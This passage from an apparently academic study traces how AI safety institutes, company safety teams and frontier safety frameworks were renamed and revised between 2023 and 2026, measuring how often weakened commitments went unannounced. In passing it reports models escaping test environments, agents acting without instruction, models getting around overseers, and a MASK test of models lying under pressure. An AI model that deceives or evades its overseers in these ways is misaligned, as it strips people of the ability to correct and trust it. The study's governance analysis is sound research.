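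In an AI company, one team might revise the section on biology, another the section on cyberattacks and a third the section on security. Each softens a sentence or two for a sensible reason. Whoever writes the public summary lists the main themes, and nobody tallies the changes. Zhu argues that this process would make reporting patchy but, unlike decoupling, would give companies no particular reason to omit the changes that weaken their commitments.

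That contrast may be too sharp. The team that built a new safeguard usually wants people to know about it, while few people are proud of a deleted promise. Zhu accepts that the people who write the summaries may just be championing their new tools. If companies do report weakenings less fully, that would only modestly favour decoupling over structural secrecy.

### Where the explanations agree

An asterisk marks a prediction that largely matches the one from decoupling.

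| Explanation | Timing | Direction | Visibility | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling under political pressure | After the government's position changes | Weaker, above all on subjects the government dislikes | Companies report weakenings less fully | General ones that offend nobody, such as flexibility |
| Learning from experience | After a test, an incident or a new model | Both stronger and weaker | Companies report both in detail | A specific finding |
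| Competition | After a rival's release or a rival's weaker policy | Weaker*, above all where promises are costly | Often open | What rivals are doing |
| Legal drafting | Around the date of a new law | Vaguer*, with additions that the law requires | Companies describe changes in general terms* | Compliance or clarity* |
| Structural secrecy | At any large revision | None in particular | Patchy, and perhaps worse for weakenings* | Sincere but incomplete |

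Weaker wording in a safety commitment is poor evidence of political pressure, because competition and cautious lawyers would also produce it. Timing is only limited help in telling these explanations apart, because the change of government, several rounds of new models and California's law all fell within about a year. The explanations can also combine. A developer that wants to drop an expensive promise for commercial reasons may wait until no government is likely to object, so that politics affects the timing but not the motive.

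Comparing how developers treated different subjects is a more useful way to distinguish political pressure from competition. The US government attacked work on bias and disliked the word "safety", but supported testing for biological and cyber threats. If developers were responding to that pressure, they should have dropped the words and kept the tests. If they were responding to competition, they should have kept the words and dropped the tests, because tests delay releases and words don't. Safety frameworks never contained much about bias, so this comparison has to include developers' other policies and the names of their teams.

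### Whether AI developers resemble ordinary companies

The corporate studies cover hundreds or thousands of companies, but only seven AI developers have published more than one labelled version of a framework. Suppose three of the seven depend heavily on the government, and the theory predicts that these three will change their frameworks most. Three developers picked at random would match the three that changed most one time in 35, but would include at least two of them 37% of the time, so anything short of a perfect result would be weak evidence.

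Because the developers are competing with each other, even seven revisions are not seven independent pieces of evidence. If one company abandons a promise and three others follow to avoid falling behind, political pressure may have affected only the first.

The technology also changes quickly enough to make old promises impractical. The imaginary company with the "Biosafety Promise" needs its biologists for 12 weeks a year if it releases three models, but for 48 weeks if it releases twelve, so it might shorten the tests even without political pressure. The categories of risk are unstable too. Mengesha describes a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures, which could be classed as a cyber risk or a biological one. A commitment that seems to have been dropped from one section may therefore have moved to another.

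The largest difference is that a safety framework can itself be the instructions staff follow, whereas deleting "diversity" from an annual report leaves recruiters' instructions in place. The better comparison may be with the personnel manuals that Dobbin studied. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without defining it, so companies wrote their own detailed rules, and judges were guided by what leading firms already did. By the time the Supreme Court endorsed grievance procedures for sexual harassment in 1998, 95% of employers had them. California and the EU have likewise based legal duties on a kind of document that AI developers were already writing, so a loosened framework at a leading company could lower what regulators expect of all developers.

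Some safety commitments apply only once a model has a particular capability, which makes it harder to tell whether names, text and practice change in the predicted order. For example, a promise to hold back any model that helps someone make a pathogen requires no action until a model can do that. If the company deletes the promise before then, its staff will carry on with the same work, but they will no longer have a rule requiring them to stop the release of such a model.

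## How AI safety programmes, teams and institutes have been renamed

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, and the US renamed its institute again in 2026. These are government bodies that test AI models, so they face different pressures than companies do. But they publish their duties and much of their research, which lets outsiders compare their work before and after a name change. Companies rarely publish enough about a safety team to allow the same comparison.

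| Date | Old name | New name | Stated reason | Remit, staff and budget | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | To reflect its focus on risks to security | Dropped bias; gained a team on criminal misuse | Both relabelling and scaling back |
| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | To end "censorship and regulations" | Kept its testing; gained work on foreign rivals and foreign regulation | Relabelling, with new duties |
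| Autumn 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | A presidential order replacing "AI" with "SI" | Same duties; $10 million a year; no permanent director | Relabelling |

### Britain drops bias and keeps the weapons tests

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said its work "won't change".

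Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little about bias, although Kraus notes that it pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. If so, the government was lowering its stated policy to match what the institute already did, which is the quicker form of recoupling. But Hogarth had an obvious interest in presenting the change as small.

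Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons technology committee that his department was dealing with bias through other schemes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also wrote that the country could not ignore possible danger from AI models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them. Danger from the models themselves has little to do with crime or conventional security, so the word "security" covered a fairly broad range of risks.

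The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the UK AI Security Institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. In his letter, Kyle describes the collaboration as existing work that would continue.

The institute dropped a subject that the Trump administration disliked and kept the tests that the administration supported, as one would expect if American pressure was the cause. But Vance's speech probably did not prompt the decision, because the government announced it alongside a new team with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic, and could hardly have arranged all this in the three days after the speech. The government may have anticipated the American position, or it may have had its own reasons for wanting to separate weapons testing from arguments about free speech.

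### Two new names for the American institute

Officials seem to have decided the American institute's duties before its name, and to have treated the two as separate decisions. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported, citing one source, that an early draft of the announcement gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, the new name did not include the word "Safety".

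The final announcement was more combative. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave the centre six duties, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors in rival countries' systems, assess international competition in AI, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Kraus identifies the opposition to foreign regulation as new.

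Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Carvao's view fits the centre's new duties well, but its later testing work mostly supports MacKenzie.

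In 2024 the Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted guidance on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse powerful models. The draft was numbered 800-1, according to a software trade association's response, SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). The renamed centre continued the series with a draft on running automated tests, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In November 2026 it returned to a subject close to misuse with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments on how to measure uplift, the help a model gives users beyond what they could do without it. NIST also lists joint work with the renamed British institute.

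One project continued through both American name changes. In February 2025 the institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the first of these appeared in October 2026. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale has tried it on roughly 30 models. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Scale's head of policy said that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject, so officials were still requesting this kind of test after they had stopped describing it as safety work.

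The second new name came from an order, unrelated to safety, that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers agencies' websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws (Free Press Journal, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Some agencies were still using "AI" in December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

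This is nearly pure relabelling. The six duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and small changes to how NIST refers to its own offices.

The centre had meanwhile started working on one of the oldest concerns of AI safety, that an AI agent might take significant actions nobody told it to take. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends ten voluntary practices for such incidents, none of which has the word "safety" in its heading. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down and checking containment before restarting the agent.

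### What the names did not reveal

The American centre changed in 2026 in ways that neither its name nor its list of duties would have shown. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The centre still issued general guidance in October and November, so the halt seems to have mainly affected its findings about individual models, which could embarrass their developers.

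The centre's leadership was also unstable. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics feared that political staff might alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money.

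The centre's budget is only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations with empty policies to avoid inspection, so OpenAI's lobbying for a stronger inspector is evidence against this prediction. The evidence is mild because OpenAI may prefer one voluntary federal tester to several demanding state regulators.

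The order of events barely supports the theory. In Britain the name and the remit changed on the same day. The US centre lost "safety" from its name more than a year before it stopped publishing its assessments. That is the predicted order, but the centre produced plenty of work in between. The loss of two directors and the White House's growing involvement are more likely to have stopped publication than the previous year's renaming.

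### Company teams and deleted promises

Most of what outsiders know about company teams comes from departing staff and journalists, and companies usually describe the changes as reorganisation.

| Date | Company | What changed | Company's explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Laid off the remaining members of its ethics and society team | General job cuts; its Office of Responsible AI would continue | Scaling back of practice |
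| November 2023 | Meta | Broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to generative AI | To bring staff closer to products | Undetermined |
| April 2024 | Google | Moved its research division's responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind | To bring them closer to where it builds models | Undetermined |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved its Superalignment team | To spread the work across its research | Scaling back of commitment, probably of practice |
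| October 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved its AGI Readiness team | Staff would move to other teams | Undetermined |
| February 2025 | Google | Deleted the weapons pledge from its AI Principles | Democracies should lead in AI | Scaling back of commitment |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic | Removed the White House commitments from its website | It still stood by them | Undetermined |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Dissolved its Mission Alignment team | Routine reorganisation | Undetermined |

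Superalignment is the clearest of the team cases because OpenAI's commitment to it included a number. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ten months later both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI kept some of the researchers but disbanded the team that was supposed to receive the 20%.

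The cases marked "undetermined" lack evidence on how many people still do the work, what they can spend, and whether they can delay a release. A responsible AI specialist who moves to a product team may gain influence over the product, or may just spend her time helping to ship it. Even if everyone keeps their job, breaking up a team can weaken responsible AI work later, because scattered specialists are less able to defend it than the equal opportunity staff whom Kelly and Dobbin described.

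Five of the six changes to teams came before the November 2024 election, so Trump's return cannot have caused them. Microsoft's also came before the White House commitments. The timing counts against the prediction that companies change names first and practice last. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team only five months after publishing its first Preparedness Framework, so it was losing staff while adding policy text. Diversity jobs likewise declined well before diversity language did.

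Several of these teams worked on fairness and the social effects of products, so what happened to them is weak evidence about tests for biological weapons. Any list like this one will also make the decline look steeper than it was, because the press reports when a company breaks up a safety team but not when it quietly hires ten more testers.

In 2018, when employees were protesting against its work on a military drone project, Google pledged in its AI Principles not to pursue certain uses of AI, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump took office, Google removed the list of uses and promised instead to use human oversight and follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It kept the title "AI Principles". The new commitment is plainly weaker, but the deletion does not show whether Google then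 did any work that the old text would have ruled out.

OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November, both while Biden was president. Competition for defence work would explain these decisions and Google's later one. The date of Google's decision suggests that politics played a part, but the new administration may have affected only the timing.

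Anthropic's deletion caused a smaller and shorter controversy. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, noticed that the 2023 White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's website. In March 2025 Anthropic responded that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. The deletion could have been careless tidying or an attempt at strategic silence. Either way, someone with an archived copy made the company restate its promise, much as Haack and Schoeneborn would expect.

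### Safety frameworks kept their titles

Seven developers have revised their safety frameworks, and five of them kept the title. Meta and xAI changed theirs, but neither old title contained the word "safety". Four of the twelve frameworks, those of Amazon, G42, Google DeepMind and Naver, have "Safety" in the title, and no developer has removed it. This is a small test, because only two of the four, Google DeepMind and Naver, have issued new versions, and Naver is a South Korean company with less reason to care what the US government thinks.

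The policies' contents changed more than their names. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy but kept the policy's name. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a survey based on the Midas Project's records, Gallagher attributes such changes mainly to competition and the absence of anyone who can make companies keep their commitments.

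This is roughly the reverse of what happened with diversity, probably because the labels carried different risks. "DEI" had become a legal liability, while a safety framework helped a developer satisfy the Seoul commitments and, later, regulators in California and Europe. xAI's new title, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, is almost the exact term in California's law. In the label-and-practice model, the benefit of the label had risen and the chance of an attack on it was low, so companies had little reason to give it up. They had more reason to weaken the promises in their frameworks, because delaying a model puts a developer at a greater disadvantage as rivals catch up.

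Dependence on the government may explain why the American institute lost the word "safety" from its name while developers' frameworks kept it. The institute gets its budget and directors from the administration, whereas developers earn most of their money elsewhere. This difference fits the prediction that the most dependent organisations change most. But a government office has to accept the name the administration chooses, so its compliance is weak evidence about how a company would behave.

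## What changed between versions of frontier safety frameworks

Developers mostly kept the names of their safety frameworks, so any retreat has to appear in the text. Zhu collected 43 framework files from all twelve developers, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. Zhu then compared, line by line, twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had revised their frameworks, tracing 710 commitments in all.

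### How to count a changed promise

Zhu counted commitments of every strength, from "must" down to "may", and treated plain descriptions of company practice, such as "we test every model", as the firmest kind. Zhu matched each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the newer version for added commitments.

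A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly the developer words it, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Removing an item from a list was material if the list defined what the company had to cover. For instance, if a company promises tests "including" four kinds of attack and later names only three, the change is material. It would not be material if the company had introduced the four kinds with "for example".

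Suppose the imaginary company with the "Biosafety Promise" deletes the word "outside", so that its own biologists can now do the four weeks of testing. That is a material change in who does the work. The company announces the change if its changelog has an entry such as "testing by outside biologists is now optional". It announces the change only in part if the entry is something like "updated our biological testing", because readers learn where to look but not what changed. The change is silent if the changelog covers only some new cyber tests.

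### The silent revision rate

The developers published some account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The lenient silent revision rate, which counts only unannounced changes, is 30% (118 ÷ 392). The strict rate also counts partly announced changes and is 64% (252 ÷ 392).

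Developers gave at least a pointer to the right passage for 70% of changes, which is enough for a reader willing to compare the two versions. A reader who relied on the company's account alone would have learned of 36%. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate of unannounced changes fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%, because one announced change was enough for a whole section to count as announced.

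Longer explanations did not disclose changes much more fully. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, yet did not announce, or only partly announced, 58 of its 86 material changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, though eight revisions are too few to measure this well. The most complete kind of account is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, and only Anthropic publishes these. Zhu checked this on one revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, but Anthropic's two written summaries did not clearly identify two of them.

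The table lists the twelve revisions by date. In the third column, "weakened" includes commitments that were removed or relocated. Additions appear only in their own column.

| Revision | Date | Weakened, out of changed commitments | Added | Silent or partly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 of 57 | 22 | 56% |
| xAI, first to second draft | February 2025 | 1 of 1 | 0 | No account |
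| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 of 32 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI, second draft to final | August 2025 | 17 of 27 | 7 | No account |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 of 23 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI, August to December | December 2025 | 1 of 4 | 5 | No account |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | February 2026 | 9 of 13 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 of 60 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 of 24 | 57 | 67% |
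| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 of 16 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI, December to June | June 2026 | 24 of 34 | 10 | No account |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 of 15 | 9 | 71% |

### Old promises mostly became weaker

Developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, and they weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these (75%). The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is excluded. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Excluding the 54 changes of this kind lowers the share to 70%.

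The 75% figure covers only earlier commitments, so it does not show whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker. Developers also added 173 commitments. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 230 of 479 changes, or 48%. Meta's April 2026 revision weakened 11 commitments and added 57.

The method also biases the count of old promises towards weakening. A commitment that already says "will" can't be worded more firmly, so on that measure it can only stay the same or weaken. A developer that becomes more careful will often write a new paragraph, which counts as an addition rather than a strengthened promise. But additions vary greatly in importance. A simple count gives equal weight to a new promise to hold an annual workshop and a deleted promise to withhold a dangerous model, though the first would not make up for the second.

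### Whether companies hide the weakenings

Decoupling theory predicts that companies will report weakened commitments less fully than strengthened ones. This held on the strict reading, under which companies left 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) unannounced or only partly announced, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). The same pattern appeared within every revision that had an account of the changes except Anthropic's first, or seven of eight.

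Zhu argues that this gap fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way information gets lost inside a large organisation. If structural secrecy were the cause, good and bad news should get lost about equally often.

On the lenient reading, however, the difference almost disappears. Companies did not mention 61 of 187 weakenings (33%) and 16 of 54 strengthenings (30%) at all, a gap that could easily be chance. They therefore mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but more vaguely, partly announcing 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. With a line such as "adjusted our testing schedule", a company discloses a change but not whether it weakened or strengthened the commitment. This still fits decoupling, since Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to protect themselves with vague statements, but it is milder than omitting bad news.

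The gap also depends heavily on one company. Google DeepMind failed to announce any of its 23 weakenings clearly, but clearly announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without its two revisions, Zhu's counts give 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, a difference of only six points. Changes within a document are not independent, because the same few people usually write the whole changelog. If direction made no difference and each revision were a coin toss, at least seven of the eight would lean the predicted way about 4% of the time. But four of the eight contain at most four strengthenings each, so coding one change differently could reverse some of them.

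Developers announced 62% of additions only partly or not at all, a share closer to that for weakenings than to that for strengthenings. This is another problem for the theory, because a company that wanted credit should advertise its new promises. Carelessness explains the pattern better than a wish for approval does.

A version of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, first coded all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. Further runs of Claude models served as checks, but no other person coded the documents independently. The models agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less well on whether the company had announced it. When two models recoded a sample of fifty, agreement on that question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change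 was announced or partly announced, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on the same distinction. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate barely changed.

The evidence therefore leans only slightly towards decoupling. It also cannot show which audience companies had in mind, because a developer that loosened a promise for commercial reasons would have the same motive to describe the change vaguely as one that loosened it to please the White House.

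### Five revisions in detail

The pooled counts weight every change equally, so they don't show what individual changes did. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. Under the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI decides case by case whether a release needs deeper testing, and if so will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". The change log lists twelve items but omits this change. It also omits a new footnote, which says that models derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

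OpenAI explained a more controversial change in both its announcement and its change log. It may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI also announced that it would handle persuasion, the risk that models manipulate people's beliefs, outside the framework. Both changes drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI thus disclosed two changes that were bound to attract attention but omitted smaller ones that few people would have noticed.

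In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The older threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to make progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024. The newer one applies to a model that "has been used" to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates". The company's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". The loss of "can" seems more significant than the loss of the doubling, which was only an example and may change little. A test before release can show what a model is able to do, while the new wording refers to what people have already done with it. Version 3.1, seven months later, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Google DeepMind clearly announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the weakenings, which is the best example of the pattern that decoupling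 predicts.

Meta's framework originally called for not releasing a model at its "high" risk threshold. Version 2 changed this to "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta's change log lists the change in almost those words. The change is less of a retreat than it appears from the log entry alone, because Meta had already told staff in the first version to reduce such a model's risk to a moderate level, and in the second it requires "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards will withstand deliberate attacks. Zhu recorded the change as mixed and, by rule, as weakened.

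Meta made an earlier, smaller and less visible edit in March 2025, when it replaced the file for version 1.1 with a new one under the same version number. The original covered models that "match or" exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or", so a model that only equalled its best rivals was no longer covered. Meta published no account of the edit. The silent revision rate excludes such replacements because it compares only labelled versions. Zhu found nine across the industry, but most only corrected spelling or repaired links.

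Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. In its change log, Microsoft said it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without stating that the minimum frequency had halved. The EU's code of practice calls for an assessment at least every twelve months. If Microsoft was referring to this rule, it lowered a voluntary standard to match a legal minimum.

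xAI once had an unusually precise rule. It would release a model only if the model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The limit was generous, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, but anybody with the test results could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each "systemic risk", with a margin of safety. The new text covers more risks but gives no number. xAI published no account of this or any of its other revisions. Between February and August 2025 it had also dropped a commitment to let outside teams test its safeguards and changed several uses of "would" to "may", though Zhu counted ten strengthened commitments in the same revision.

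### Separate documents for regulators

Brunsson's account of organised hypocrisy suggests that companies will write different promises for different audiences. Two developers now have a document written for regulators as well as their older framework, so the promises in each can be compared.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and had reached version 2 by July 2026. The framework has an itemised changelog, but Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer on the website that hosts it, so readers cannot check the changes Anthropic reports. Some material moved into the framework from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 of that policy contained detailed expectations for auditing the company's security, including independent checks of its risk assessments, sample-based audits of its controls and tests by well-known experts. Version 3.0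 left these out. The nearest passage in the compliance framework describes Anthropic's security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's account of version 3.0 does not connect this passage to the omitted expectations.

A reader of the Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore conclude that Anthropic had dropped the audits, and a reader of both documents would find a shorter promise in the compliance framework, which is meant for regulators. This partly supports the prediction. But in July 2026 Anthropic also revised the compliance framework's threshold for automated AI research to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, published two weeks earlier. A company that wanted to tell its audiences different things would have little reason to do this.

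OpenAI's two documents differ mostly in what they cover. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document, applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around its overseers. The older Preparedness Framework also covers powerful AI agents that only staff use and requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models, but it addresses only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the legal definitions, and California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

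OpenAI made broader commitments about development in its public document but used a lower threshold for harm in the one for regulators, so neither is stricter in every respect. The lower threshold comes from the laws' definitions, and OpenAI openly described its voluntary practices as going beyond what the law requires, so the differences look more like legal drafting than hypocrisy. Of the two companies' commitments, Anthropic's on security audits come closest to being firm in one document and loose in the other.

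### Scores for the text

Counting changes does not show how strong a framework was to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scores all twelve developers on 65 criteria. Each criterion has a checklist, for example whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept. Scores run from 0% if the framework does not mention the subject to 100% if its treatment is exemplary, and a commitment worded "may consider" scores lower than one worded "will". Low scores were to be expected because the benchmark comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules.

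Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is relevant to G42's third-place ranking. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, before the revision that removed its commitment to pause.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers, also weakened the largest shares of the commitments they changed in a major revision (94% and 93%, respectively). A company whose first framework made few firm commitments had fewer to weaken. Ranking developers by how much they weakened their commitments would therefore partly penalise those that had promised most.

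Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may change a public commitment without changing its internal practice. Ratings of a framework's text can also differ widely from ratings that use other evidence. In their comparison, Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind on the wording of its framework, but AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers factors such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

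In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its promise to give outside testers access. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. So despite the weaker wording, OpenAI was not shutting outsiders out, at least by then. But these assessments are a pilot, and under the looser wording OpenAI could end them without breaking its framework.

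### Politics, competition or law

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the share of changed commitments that developers weakened did not rise, although it should have if political pressure caused the weakening. The share was 82% in October 2024, 76% across the revisions of 2025 and 72% across those of 2026. The 2024 figure comes from a single revision by Anthropic, so it cannot establish what was normal under Biden, but it shows that a company could weaken most of the commitments it revised while the US government was still encouraging such commitments.

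Naver, which depends little on the US government, weakened 73% of the commitments it changed, while Microsoft, a large supplier to that government, weakened 69%. The comparison is rough because Naver's first framework is now public only as a summary web page, but it does not support the prediction that the companies most dependent on the US government change their frameworks most.

OpenAI's decision on persuasion is the best candidate for a change made under political influence. It came three months after Trump took office, and the new administration regarded much work on disinformation as censorship. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and it continued to ban the use of its products for political campaigning. Other developers moved in the opposite direction, despite any objection the same administration may have had. Google DeepMind's version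 3.0 covers harmful manipulation, and Anthropic added the subject to its compliance framework in March 2026. Developers also kept biological and cyber threats in their frameworks, as the theory predicts for subjects the administration supported, but they also had commercial and legal reasons to do so.

The wording of several frameworks points more directly to competition. By May 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI had clauses that allowed them to relax their safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones. In September, Google DeepMind introduced a provision for considering how much risk its model would add to what competitors had already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that, under such clauses, if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. The companies stated these clauses in their frameworks, and OpenAI publicised its own, as one would expect if they wanted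 their rivals to share the blame.

Companies also copied stricter practices from each other. OpenAI cited Anthropic's policy as a parallel to its new reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta's framework as an influence on its criteria for choosing risks. Competition therefore cannot explain every similarity between frameworks. If three of them share a clause, two companies may have copied it from the third.

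New law clearly affected particular documents. California's disclosure rules took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI published its retitled framework on 30 December. In that version, xAI weakened only one commitment, strengthened three and added five. Microsoft gave regulation as the reason for its new schedule. But revisions did not become easier to follow. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions with an account before the rules took effect and 67% for the five after. The rise may mean nothing, because there were so few revisions and the companies in each group were different.

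Sometimes a company revises its rules because events have made them outdated. In the second version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It was still using that version in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's stricter safeguards to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about its forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

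OpenAI changed its practice before its written commitments. By mid-August, as Constantin reported, it had slowed some training and introduced monitoring that added roughly 20% to the computing cost, while it was still rewriting its safety framework. Six weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the safety documentation that OpenAI thought companies should require before continuing a large training run, but OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify it. This order fits a company learning from experience and is the reverse of the prediction that promises return before practice. Politics can't be ruled out entirely, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that developers were already under growing scrutiny after models had escaped their test environments. But that scrutiny followed from the same incidents and pushed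 towards more safety work.

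## Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. It required the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that commitment and publicly defended the decision. The simplest form of decoupling theory does not predict this, because a company that made a promise for show could have kept it published and ignored it.

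### The wording from 2023 to 2026

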